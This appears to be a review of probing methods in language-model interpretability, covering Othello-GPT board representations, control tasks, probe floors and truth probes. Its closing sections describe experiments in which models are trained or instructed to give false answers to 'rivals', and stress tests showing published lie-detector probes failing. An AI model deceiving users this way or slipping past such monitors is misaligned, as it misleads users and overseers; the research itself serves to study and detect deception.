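Sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels, provide some support for ownership. These networks learn to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, which researchers then inspect. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* notes that the interpretable features it found in chess and Othello networks usually concerned the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Because the autoencoders' training didn't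 specify which player's view to take, this is better evidence for ownership than the accuracy of probes trained separately for each player. However, it is a general observation, without a count of how many features followed each variable.

### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that probes are prone to spurious correlations, so they looked for evidence that doesn't rely on probes. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When the models were trained on all the random games, each one's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

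To compare two models, they gave both the same games and learned a linear map that brought one model's final-layer activations as close as possible to the other's. They then measured the cosine similarity of the matched activations, which is 100% if two vectors point the same way. For GPT-2 and Bart on random games, the similarity was 93.1% when the map was learned from matched positions and 91.3% when it was learned without being given the matches. Other pairs were less similar; Llama 2 and Mistral, for example, reached 74.2% and 72.6%.

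Comparing two models with a linear map cannot show whether they store color or ownership, because the map can match them if both store color or if both store ownership. Matching would fail only if one stored color and the other ownership, since no linear map turns color and turn into ownership. A high similarity could therefore suggest that the models share a format, but not which one. Even that conclusion requires the similarity to come from how the models represent the discs, and it might instead come from something simpler, such as how far the game has progressed.

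Another reason for caution is that Yuan and Søgaard used models trained on only 20,000 games for these comparisons. On random games, these models' top predictions were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. Similar activations in such models are weak evidence that the models have learned the board in the same way, and do not replace a pair of rival probes.

### Tensor-product probes

An ordinary linear probe for ownership has 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. It cannot express that "mine on C4" and "mine on D4" share a label, or that C4 and D4 are neighbors. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (May 2026) tests whether these directions share a structure.

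A tensor-product probe learns one vector rₛ for each square s and one vector f꜀ for each label c. It also learns a linear map M that turns an activation x into a matrix M(x). The score for label c on square s is

rₛᵀ M(x) f꜀,

and the probe chooses the label with the highest score. With 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each label, the probe has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe, and both reach 99% accuracy. The two numbers for each label turn out to have a simple meaning. One mainly separates empty squares from filled ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

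The products in the formula are products of learned weights, so after training the score is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The probe therefore can't multiply ownership by the turn, and a tensor-product probe for color should fail on Othello-GPT for the same reason as an ordinary linear one. The tensor-product probe's success with ownership is the same kind of evidence as a linear probe's, and it also shows that the 192 directions can be built from fewer parts.

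When the researchers compressed the ordinary probe to about the same number of weights with a standard method, its accuracy fell to 85%, so overlap among the 192 directions doesn't fully explain why the new probe needs fewer weights. They also found that the learned square vectors reflect the geometry of the board, since about 60% of the nearest neighbors of a square's vector belong to squares that touch it. The directions of the ordinary linear probes can be recovered from the new probe almost unchanged, but this is unsurprising if each square gets 64 numbers, because the new probe is then only the ordinary one written differently.

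Later in 2026, Cao and colleagues trained both probes under the same conditions and found accuracies of 99.2% for the tensor-product probe and 99.4% for the linear one. Neither study claims that Othello-GPT itself calculates with tensor products. The probes describe how the ownership directions are related. They don't provide a new test of whether the model represents ownership or color, because their training labels were already "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

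### Whose turn is it after a skipped move?

The evidence that the network represents ownership rather than color does not show which player it treats as the current one. It could track whose turn it is under the rules, or it could treat odd moves as Black's and even moves as White's. The two can differ only after a player forfeits a turn.

How the games are written down also affects whether a forfeit separates the candidates. Nanda describes a 61st token for passing. If the move lists used it, a pass would take up a position, so the players would strictly alternate and the two candidates would always agree. But the vocabulary Li and colleagues describe has no such token, and the games Cao and colleagues used don't mark forfeits either. The problem doesn't arise in chess, where players can't pass.

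The Othello studies decided in different ways which discs were "mine":

| Study | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|
| Nanda | Odd or even move, without the last five moves |
| Nanda and colleagues | Odd or even move |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Length of the input, by their description |
| *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* | Odd or even move |
| Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* | Player to move under the rules |
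| Cao and colleagues | Player to move, from replaying each game on a board |

Baldwin trained a new network of the same design on five million random games and pointed out that switching the labels on every other move is not enough, because players sometimes have to pass, especially near the end. With labels that accounted for passes, linear probes on layers 5 to 8 were more than 97% accurate. Baldwin also trained linear probes to predict which color would move next, and their accuracy soon exceeded 99%.

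That second result doesn't settle the question. If forfeits affect less than 1% of positions, a probe that detects only whether the move number is odd or even will also score above 99%. Settling it requires the probe's score on positions after a forfeit, and the overall figure includes too few of those to show it.

The same problem affects the ownership scores. Suppose one game in twenty contains a single forfeit, which makes the odd-and-even labels wrong for the last five positions. Nearly all squares are full by then, so about 0.4% of all labels are wrong. The best ownership probe of Nanda and colleagues scored 99.6%, so its whole error is about the same size. A probe that followed the rules perfectly would get that score, and so would a probe that followed the move number and made a few ordinary mistakes.

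Comparing studies doesn't show which version of the turn the network stores either. Cao and colleagues' linear probe scored 99.4% with labels from replayed games, and Nanda and colleagues' scored 99.4% at about the same depth with odd-and-even labels. If few labels differ, the two scores have to be close whichever version the network stores. Each team also trained and tested its probe on the same kind of labels, so if the network stores both versions, each probe could have found the one it was trained on.

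Nanda and colleagues noticed that their probes became less accurate late in the game. They suggested that the network may not need the full board at that stage, or that the board may be hard to compute. Wrong labels might also explain part of the drop. Forfeits are most common near the end, so some of the apparent mistakes could be correct answers that the researchers marked as wrong. Rescoring the same probes with labels from replayed games would show how many.

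An easy test could decide between the two candidates, but nobody appears to have published it. A researcher could train an ownership probe only on games without forfeits, where both sets of labels agree, and then apply it to positions after a single forfeit in other games. In those positions, as in Nanda's test with odd and even moves, each prediction about a disc can match only one candidate.

The network's predictions give some evidence of which way the result might go. Li and colleagues found that its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. If the network mistook the player to move after every forfeit, it would often propose moves that only the other player could make, and the rate would probably be higher. Some part of the network therefore seems to take forfeits into account. But that part could come after the layers that researchers probed, so the ownership coordinate in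 the middle of the network might still follow the move number.

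## Comparing a probe with what the input already reveals

Counting the moves in an Othello game shows whether the latest one was odd- or even-numbered. Much of the board is almost as easy to work out. A square outside the center is empty if no one has played there, and a disc that White placed is still white more often than not. If simple features like these predict the board as well as a probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the network has computed anything beyond those features.

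In Othello, the color a disc had when a player placed it is another variable that a probe for the disc's present color may have found. The two colors differ only if the disc has flipped an odd number of times, so a probe for one will often be right about the other.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

A probe for parts of speech can do well by recognizing each word and remembering its usual label. To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags. A word keeps its random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

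On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probe with the hidden layer could easily owe its extra 0.1 points on parts of speech to its greater ability to memorize.

Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and colleagues object that a word with a fixed random label is never ambiguous, unlike many real words, so the control is a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Even a highly selective probe may be reading a correlated variable, because selectivity measures only memorization.

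Another common practice is to train one probe on the activations and one on a simple baseline, such as a list of numbers that represents the word regardless of context, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is misleading if the activations contain only what the baseline lacks. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, such as "google" as a verb. Because such cases are rare, a probe on this layer would score lower than the baseline, even though the layer contains the information the baseline is missing.

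*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solves this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe gets the baseline and the activations, the other gets the baseline and a row of zeros, and the difference between their scores is what the activations add. When the baseline and each layer of ELMo had separate probes, the first layer offered 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the baseline, and the second layer offered 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the apparent loss from the first layer to the second was information about the word itself, which the baseline already supplied.

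### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Conditional probing shows how much the activations add, but not how much they could have added. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplies the missing figure by placing each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a stated set of simple input features. The ceiling is the best score that any predictor can reach from the whole input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

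normalized score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a quantity T, Garg measures all three scores by R², the share of T's variance that the predictions explain. If O stands for the simple features, the floor is

1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known and E is the average over the data. The ceiling is the same expression with the whole input in place of O. A probe can score below the floor, for example if the network has discarded some of the simple features. The floor is the level a probe must exceed before its score counts as evidence of anything beyond them.

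Garg tested the idea on small transformers that pool the results of simulated scientific studies. The right weight for each study depends on its sampling error, which the network receives as input, and on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the network has to infer from the results. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight, and the simple features were the sampling errors alone. In this artificial setting Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly:

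| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom on the noisier data, but the headroom was smaller because noisy results contain less information about how much the true effects vary. The probe score alone would wrongly suggest that the network's representation had become much worse. Conditional probing would not have corrected this, because the gain from adding the activations also fell by about half.

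Headroom can also shrink because the baseline is already accurate. If the target hardly depends on anything the network has to infer, simple input features predict it almost perfectly. Early in an Othello game, for example, few discs have been flipped, so a list of who placed each disc gives nearly the whole board state.

### Othello without flips

For Othello-GPT, Garg asked how well one can predict the board from features that don't require simulating flips. The smallest set of features contains only the square's position and the move number. The next set adds whether one of the last four moves filled the square, which player made that move, and how far the square is from the latest move. The largest set adds whether any move has filled the square, who made it, and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped.

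Garg then trained probes and floor predictors on positions from 1,000 random games, with separate games for training and testing. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. The best constant answer, "empty", is right 46% of the time. The last three columns give the share of the headroom that each probe recovered, with the probe's accuracy in the column heading.

| Features behind the floor | Floor (color, ownership) | Linear color (0.745) | Nonlinear color (0.89) | Linear ownership (0.986) |
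|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and move number | 0.62, 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66, 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80, 0.81 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The linear color probe scores 74.5%, below the floor of 80% that a predictor reaches without access to the network, so it gives no evidence that the network computes flips. Compared only with 46%, the same score would suggest that the probe had found something, perhaps a weak or partial encoding of color. The linear ownership probe recovers 92% of what flips add to the board, which is strong evidence that the network computes flips. Without the floor, the raw scores suggest that the network encodes ownership better than color.

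The comparison is slightly unfair to the color probe, because the 80% comes from a nonlinear predictor. When all the predictors are linear, the same features give about 77% accuracy for color, still just above the probe's 74.5%. Adding the activations to these features changed the accuracy by −0.1 points for color and +18.0 points for ownership. So even a linear color probe that also had the placements would get no extra information about flips from the activations.

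Garg concludes that disc placement explains the linear color probe's accuracy. Recognizing the empty squares and guessing the color of every disc is even simpler and comes close, with about 73% accuracy. The probe therefore seems to have found little besides which squares are filled, whereas the placement features get the color of 64% of the discs right.

The 45% for the nonlinear color probe needs more caution because Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original studies. Nanda and colleagues' nonlinear color probe reached 98.7%, which would recover roughly 93% of the headroom above the same floor. With enough data, then, normalized scores for nonlinear probes separate color from ownership no better than raw scores do. The two floors are almost equal, so normalizing mainly stretches the existing difference between the probes and gives the scores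 a meaningful zero. If it were the same player's turn in every position, the floors would be identical and normalizing could not separate the two variables.

The floor also depends on which features are allowed. The linear color probe recovers a third of the headroom above the simplest features and none above the richest. Garg notes that adding a rough rule for guessing flips would raise the floor further and lower every normalized score. An exact rule would raise the floor to 1 and leave no headroom, so there is no natural point at which to stop adding features. Garg recommends choosing the features before seeing the probe scores and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting a series of floors like the one in the table.

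Garg's data also strengthen the evidence that the network's predictions take forfeited turns into account. The network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those after a forfeit. A network that inferred whose turn it was from the move number would, right after a forfeit, predict moves for the player who has none. These figures measure only the output, so they don't show which version of the turn the ownership coordinate follows.

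### Places and dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) trained linear probes on the language model Llama-2 to predict the locations of named places and the dates of named people, works and headlines. The names contain clues, such as the state in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg computed floors from spelling alone, by counting every sequence of two to four characters in a name. The table gives R² for the smallest (7 billion parameters) and largest (70 billion) models, and the share of the headroom that each probe recovered.

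| Target | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Headroom recovered (7B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75%, 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21%, 54% |

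The smaller model's probes score 0.79 on both historical figures and entertainment. Spelling accounts for most of the historical figures score but little of the entertainment score, so the entertainment score is much stronger evidence of what the model has learned.

In New York, the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's is below that range. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and the larger model may score higher because it makes better use of such clues. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but when they held out whole boroughs from training, their probes did only slightly better than chance on places in those boroughs.

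On the scale of the world or the United States, the probes clearly find more than spelling, but the additional information could be any of several things. A probe of a model that had learned only which country each place is in would also beat the spelling floor, because spelling often doesn't reveal the country, and knowing the country narrows down the coordinates a great deal. Testing this possibility would require including the country among the features used to compute the floor.

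The normalized scores here are also less exact than those for Othello. No one knows how well an ideal predictor could locate a place from its name, so Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive score. A better predictor based on spelling might raise the floor, which would mean the reported scores are too high. Garg treats the results as approximate.

### Truth and user attributes

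The accuracy achievable from the input alone varies just as much for probes that predict whether a statement is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported that language models represent truth along a direction. Garg found that counts of words and characters predict truth little better than chance on most of the paper's datasets, but are right 97% to 99% of the time on the two that compare the sizes of two numbers. This is presumably because a statement that begins "ninety-five is larger than" is usually true. A probe that does well on these two datasets may have found only this pattern.

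Testing on a different kind of statement removes this shortcut. A word-count classifier that Garg trained on the number comparisons was right 49% of the time on translations from Spanish to English, while the published probes, trained on the same comparisons, scored 97%. The probes therefore use something that both kinds of statement share and that word counts don't capture. In other pairs of datasets, the link between words and truth reverses, so the floor falls well below chance. The normalized score is then meaningless, so Garg compares the raw scores instead.

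For user attributes, a probe can score only slightly higher than a baseline that uses the input text alone. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute.

| Attribute | Floor from wording | Published probe |
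|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

All four probe scores lie within the floor's margin of error. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the chatbot, scored slightly below the floor. Because the floor leaves so little room for improvement, small differences produce large normalized scores. Two points above the floor become 27% for gender, and one point below it becomes −24% for education. The word counts partly reflect the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

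The chatbot may still represent its user. The simulated users revealed their attributes in what they wrote, so the probe scores would be the same whether or not the chatbot represented those attributes. Distinguishing the two cases requires conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attributes.

Similar comparisons in other studies have had mixed results. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers based on short word sequences usually exceeded 95% accuracy at recognizing harmful prompts, while probes reached 98% or more. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, classifiers using activations scored 0.97 at recognizing positive and negative sentiment, compared with 0.83 for those using word counts, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that only counts words fails on phrases such as "not bad". *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict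 what capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right about the property in question 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings.

### Predicting activations from features

All the probes discussed so far predict a variable from activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead use what they call an encoding probe, a regression that predicts the activations from several sets of features at once. To measure what one set contributes beyond all the others, they remove it, fit the regression again and see how much the unexplained share of the activations' variance rises.

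For example, an ordinary probe for part of speech might succeed because the activations identify the word, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. In that case, removing part of speech from an encoding probe that also includes word identity would make no difference, because word identity explains the same variance. If the unexplained share of the variance rises, the activations contain something about grammar that the words alone don't explain.

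Suppose a coordinate equals M, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and that C has the same two values but differs from M on 4% of the data. An ordinary probe on this coordinate scores 100% for M and 96% for C. An encoding probe, which predicts the coordinate from the variables, is perfect with both variables or with M alone. With C alone, it leaves about 15% of the variance unexplained, because the correlation between C and M is 1 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.92 and C therefore explains 0.92² ≈ 85%. This rise in unexplained variance when M is removed is evidence that the coordinate encodes M, although noise in real activations could hide a small rise. If M and C never differ, removing either makes no difference, and neither kind of probe can show which one the coordinate encodes.

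The method showed that, in both the text model BERT and the speech model wav2vec2, grammatical features contributed even when the regression already included features of the individual words. This counts against the idea that probes for grammar succeed only because they detect individual words.

How easily a probe can read a variable doesn't show how much of the activations that variable accounts for. An ordinary probe on wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet removing speech sounds from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did. After Shen and colleagues trained the model further to recognize speakers, removing the speaker had the larger effect in the top layers. Speech sounds contributed almost nothing there, although an ordinary probe could still identify them well above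 the baseline.

Like a baseline computed from the input, an encoding probe depends on the features that researchers supply. The word features consisted of 100 numbers, and cutting them to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of the original. Words therefore seemed important partly because the researchers described them in more detail. The regression is also linear, so it can miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly.

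Neither a large contribution nor a score far above the floor shows that the network uses a variable to produce its output, because later layers may ignore a coordinate that accounts for much of the variance. They may also rely on one that accounts for very little.

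## Test data on which the candidates disagree

When two variables always agree in the data, neither a floor nor an encoding probe can separate them. A more direct test is to collect examples on which the variables differ and check which one the probe's output matches. Ordinary Othello games already contain such examples, because each change of turn switches which color belongs to the player about to move. For language models, researchers usually have to write them.

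### Crossing the candidates

A probe trained to recognize true statements might instead have found how probable the text is, meaning how likely a language model is to produce it. Many true statements are also probable, such as "The city of Paris is in France." But truth and probability can differ when a statement is negated. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) notes that the language model Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although that completion makes the statement false.

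Sorting statements by whether they are true or false and probable or improbable gives four cells. The counts below are for an imaginary test set of 10,000 statements. The number in parentheses is how many statements in that cell the probe correctly classifies as true or false.

| | Probable | Improbable |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France: 4,900 (4,895) | Paris is not in Japan: 100 (5) |
| False | Paris is not in France: 100 (5) | Paris is in Japan: 4,900 (4,895) |

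The probe classifies 9,800 of the 10,000 statements correctly as true or false, an accuracy of 98%. On the 200 statements where truth and probability disagree, it is right about only 10, or 5%. Because each variable has just two values, the other 190 answers are correct about probability. As a probe for probability, it therefore scores 95% on the 200 statements and 99.8% on the whole set.

A probe that had found neither variable would get about half of the 200 statements right. A score of 5% means the probe follows probability, or something that matches probability on these statements, such as whether the two place names often occur together. The score doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of truth, because a probe trained on all four cells might still find one.

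A dataset's usefulness depends on how the candidates are related in it. In the table, A and B each have two equally common values.

| Relation between A and B | Share of examples on which they agree | Accuracy for A of a probe that has found B | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliased | 100% | 100% | Cannot separate them |
| Independent | 50% | 50% | Training and testing |
| Perfectly anti-correlated | 0% | 0% | Testing a probe trained on other data |

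Perfectly anti-correlated data make the sharpest test, but they are unsuitable for training a new probe. If every true statement is improbable and every false one is probable, the labels "true" and "improbable" apply to the same statements, and the two variables are aliased again. Training a probe for truth alone requires all four combinations of true or false with probable or improbable, ideally in equal numbers.

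### Truth and probability

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability in their datasets. It was 0.85 for statements about the locations of cities and 0.95 for translations from Spanish. For the negated versions of these statements, it was −0.63 and −0.89.

They then trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token, so the probes could learn only about probability. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where the two are anti-correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements did better on average, which suggests that the models represent something about truth beyond probability. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data helped mainly with negated translations,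 where truth and probability disagree most. So the probes trained without negations had probably relied partly on a variable that negation reverses.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this step on its own by training four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and testing them on the negated versions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse. On Llama-2-7B the probes did no better than chance on any topic, but on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct they beat chance on all six.

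Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent direction for truth. Their results could also mean that these models have such a direction and the probe missed it. In affirmative statements, truth is closely tied to its correlates, so the probe may have picked the direction of a correlate instead. Training on affirmative and negated statements together, and testing on new topics, would help to show which explanation is right.

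Even with negations, data in which every statement is either true or false can't distinguish "true" from "not false". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) add statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common truth probes confidently label many of these as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for true, false and neither, and report that 16 language models encode a third signal distinct from those for true and false. However, the invented names are also unfamiliar words, so the third signal might just represent unfamiliarity.

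### When the truth is also the expected answer

Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a language model answers falsely on purpose. They often train such a probe on cases where the model answers truthfully and then apply it to cases where the model may not. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training data can make a probe score below chance on the second kind of case. A below-chance score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it.

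In the experiments, a prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the prompt specifies which letter stands for which value. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading the letter alone.

Let T be the true value, written as +1 or −1, and let R be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The answer that the game prescribes is

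S = R × T.

Ownership, turn and color in Othello are related in the same way. If the training data contain only allies, the truth and the prescribed answer always match, so fitting a probe to either one gives the same probe.

With a rival, S = −T. Every trial that counts as positive for the truth counts as negative for the prescribed answer, which reverses each of the comparisons that make up the AUROC. If ties count as half, the probe's two scores on rival trials must satisfy

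AUROC for S = 1 − AUROC for T.

A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth therefore scores 0.994 for the answer the game prescribes. One could describe it either as a truth probe that fails almost completely or as a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained some models to play the game by rewarding the prescribed answers and used the prompt to tell others how to play. The table gives the final-layer AUROC for the truth on rival trials.

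| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
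| Mistral-7B, trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe can still recover the true value when the model gives every rival a false answer. The probe cannot get the true value by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because the truth is the exclusive-or of the two, which a linear probe cannot compute from them. The final layer must therefore contain further information about the true value in a form that a linear probe can read.

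The algebra doesn't determine which variable a probe fitted on allies will follow. In one run of Gemma-2-9B, such a probe still ranked rival trials by the truth at layer 16, but its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. This change may occur because the later layers prepare the answer.

The inverted probes might also be tracking the answer that the model is about to give. When the model plays perfectly, that answer always equals the prescribed one, so the test data can't distinguish these two candidates. Trials on which the model makes a mistake could, but Jayabahu doesn't report this comparison. The models in the last two rows of the table gave every rival the same answer. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the model's own answer was unrelated to either, and the probes did not invert. This may be because the inverted probes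 were reading the coming answer, or because these two models never computed the prescribed one.

The probes fitted on both kinds of users had about 700 training examples, and those fitted only on allies had about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Still, too few examples would normally push a score toward 0.5, so the smaller training set probably doesn't explain scores near 0.

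A greater limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may only be reading a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both kinds of users stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated value by layer 4. This delay suggests that the later layers compute the value. However, Jayabahu tried and failed to train a model on this version to give false answers only to rivals. The most striking result, a near-zero score on a model trained to answer falsely, therefore comes only from the game in which the prompt states the value.

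### Measuring partial aliasing

Often two candidates agree on most of the data but not all of it. Some deception probes learn to distinguish a model that has been told to be honest from one told to deceive. The probe may have found the instruction to deceive, or it may have found that the model lied. Jayabahu calculates how often these two labels agree. If h is the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, d is the rate when told to deceive, and the two instructions are equally common, the share of agreement is

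γ = ½ × [(1 − h) + d].

The formula applies to cases in which the deceptive instruction asks for a lie. It needs only the model's answers, so researchers can use it before training a probe. A Gemma-2-9B model lied in 0% of cases under the honest instruction and in 89% under a mild instruction to deceive, so γ is 0.945. To expect at least 25 cases on which the labels disagree, researchers need 25 / (1 − 0.945), or about 455 cases. At γ = 0.99 they need 2,500, and at γ = 1 no number is enough because the labels never disagree.

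Twenty-five cases is a low minimum, because a probe that is right on half of them has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. Jayabahu found that one estimate in the same project had used only five cases.

### Stress tests for lie detectors

There are several candidates for what published lie detectors detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on the language models Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

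The main dataset has 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*, for a total of 8,916 answers. In this version, truth and the choice of prompt are aliased, because the prompt alone is enough to tell which answers are true. A second version places both answers after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguishes true answers from false ones. The true answer is then the one that the model is less likely to give and that goes against its instructions.

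This second version reverses several candidates together, so von Klinski and colleagues also built three datasets that each target one of them:

| Candidate set against truth | Situation | True answer | False answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz in which wrong answers have been earning points asks whether 11 is prime | Yes | No, now far more likely | 200 |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may give either answer | 42 | 13 | 200 |
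| Compliance | The prompt demands the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets | (13) | [11] | 400 |

The next table gives the AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. "Separate prompts" and "same prompt" are the two versions of the main dataset.

| Probe and what its training contrasted | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth: true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
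| Marks/Bürger Lie: the same statements as chat answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou RepE: instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE: nearly the same instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay: honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie: replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
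| Cundy DolusChat: true and false answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair: "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description: "yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

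Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column, where they could succeed by recognizing the prompt. When both answers followed the same prompt, Did-You-Lie's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful.

On the compliance dataset, eight of the nine earlier versions scored below chance, ranking a wrong sum in the right brackets above a right sum in the wrong brackets. The exception, Self-Description, scored 0.000 for persona belief, so it is no better a guide to truth. In the compliance dataset, the wrong sums may also be likelier outputs than the right ones, since a model told to use square brackets will rarely produce round ones. But Marks/Bürger Lie and Did-You-Lie both scored 1.000 on the likelihood dataset, so likelihood probably doesn't explain their failures here.

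Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that truth and compliance are correlated in the probes' training data. This explanation fits the probes trained on instructions better than it fits Marks/Bürger Truth, which was trained on plain statements with no instructions to follow and still scored 0.070. A broader candidate, such as whether anything is wrong with an answer, may account for both.

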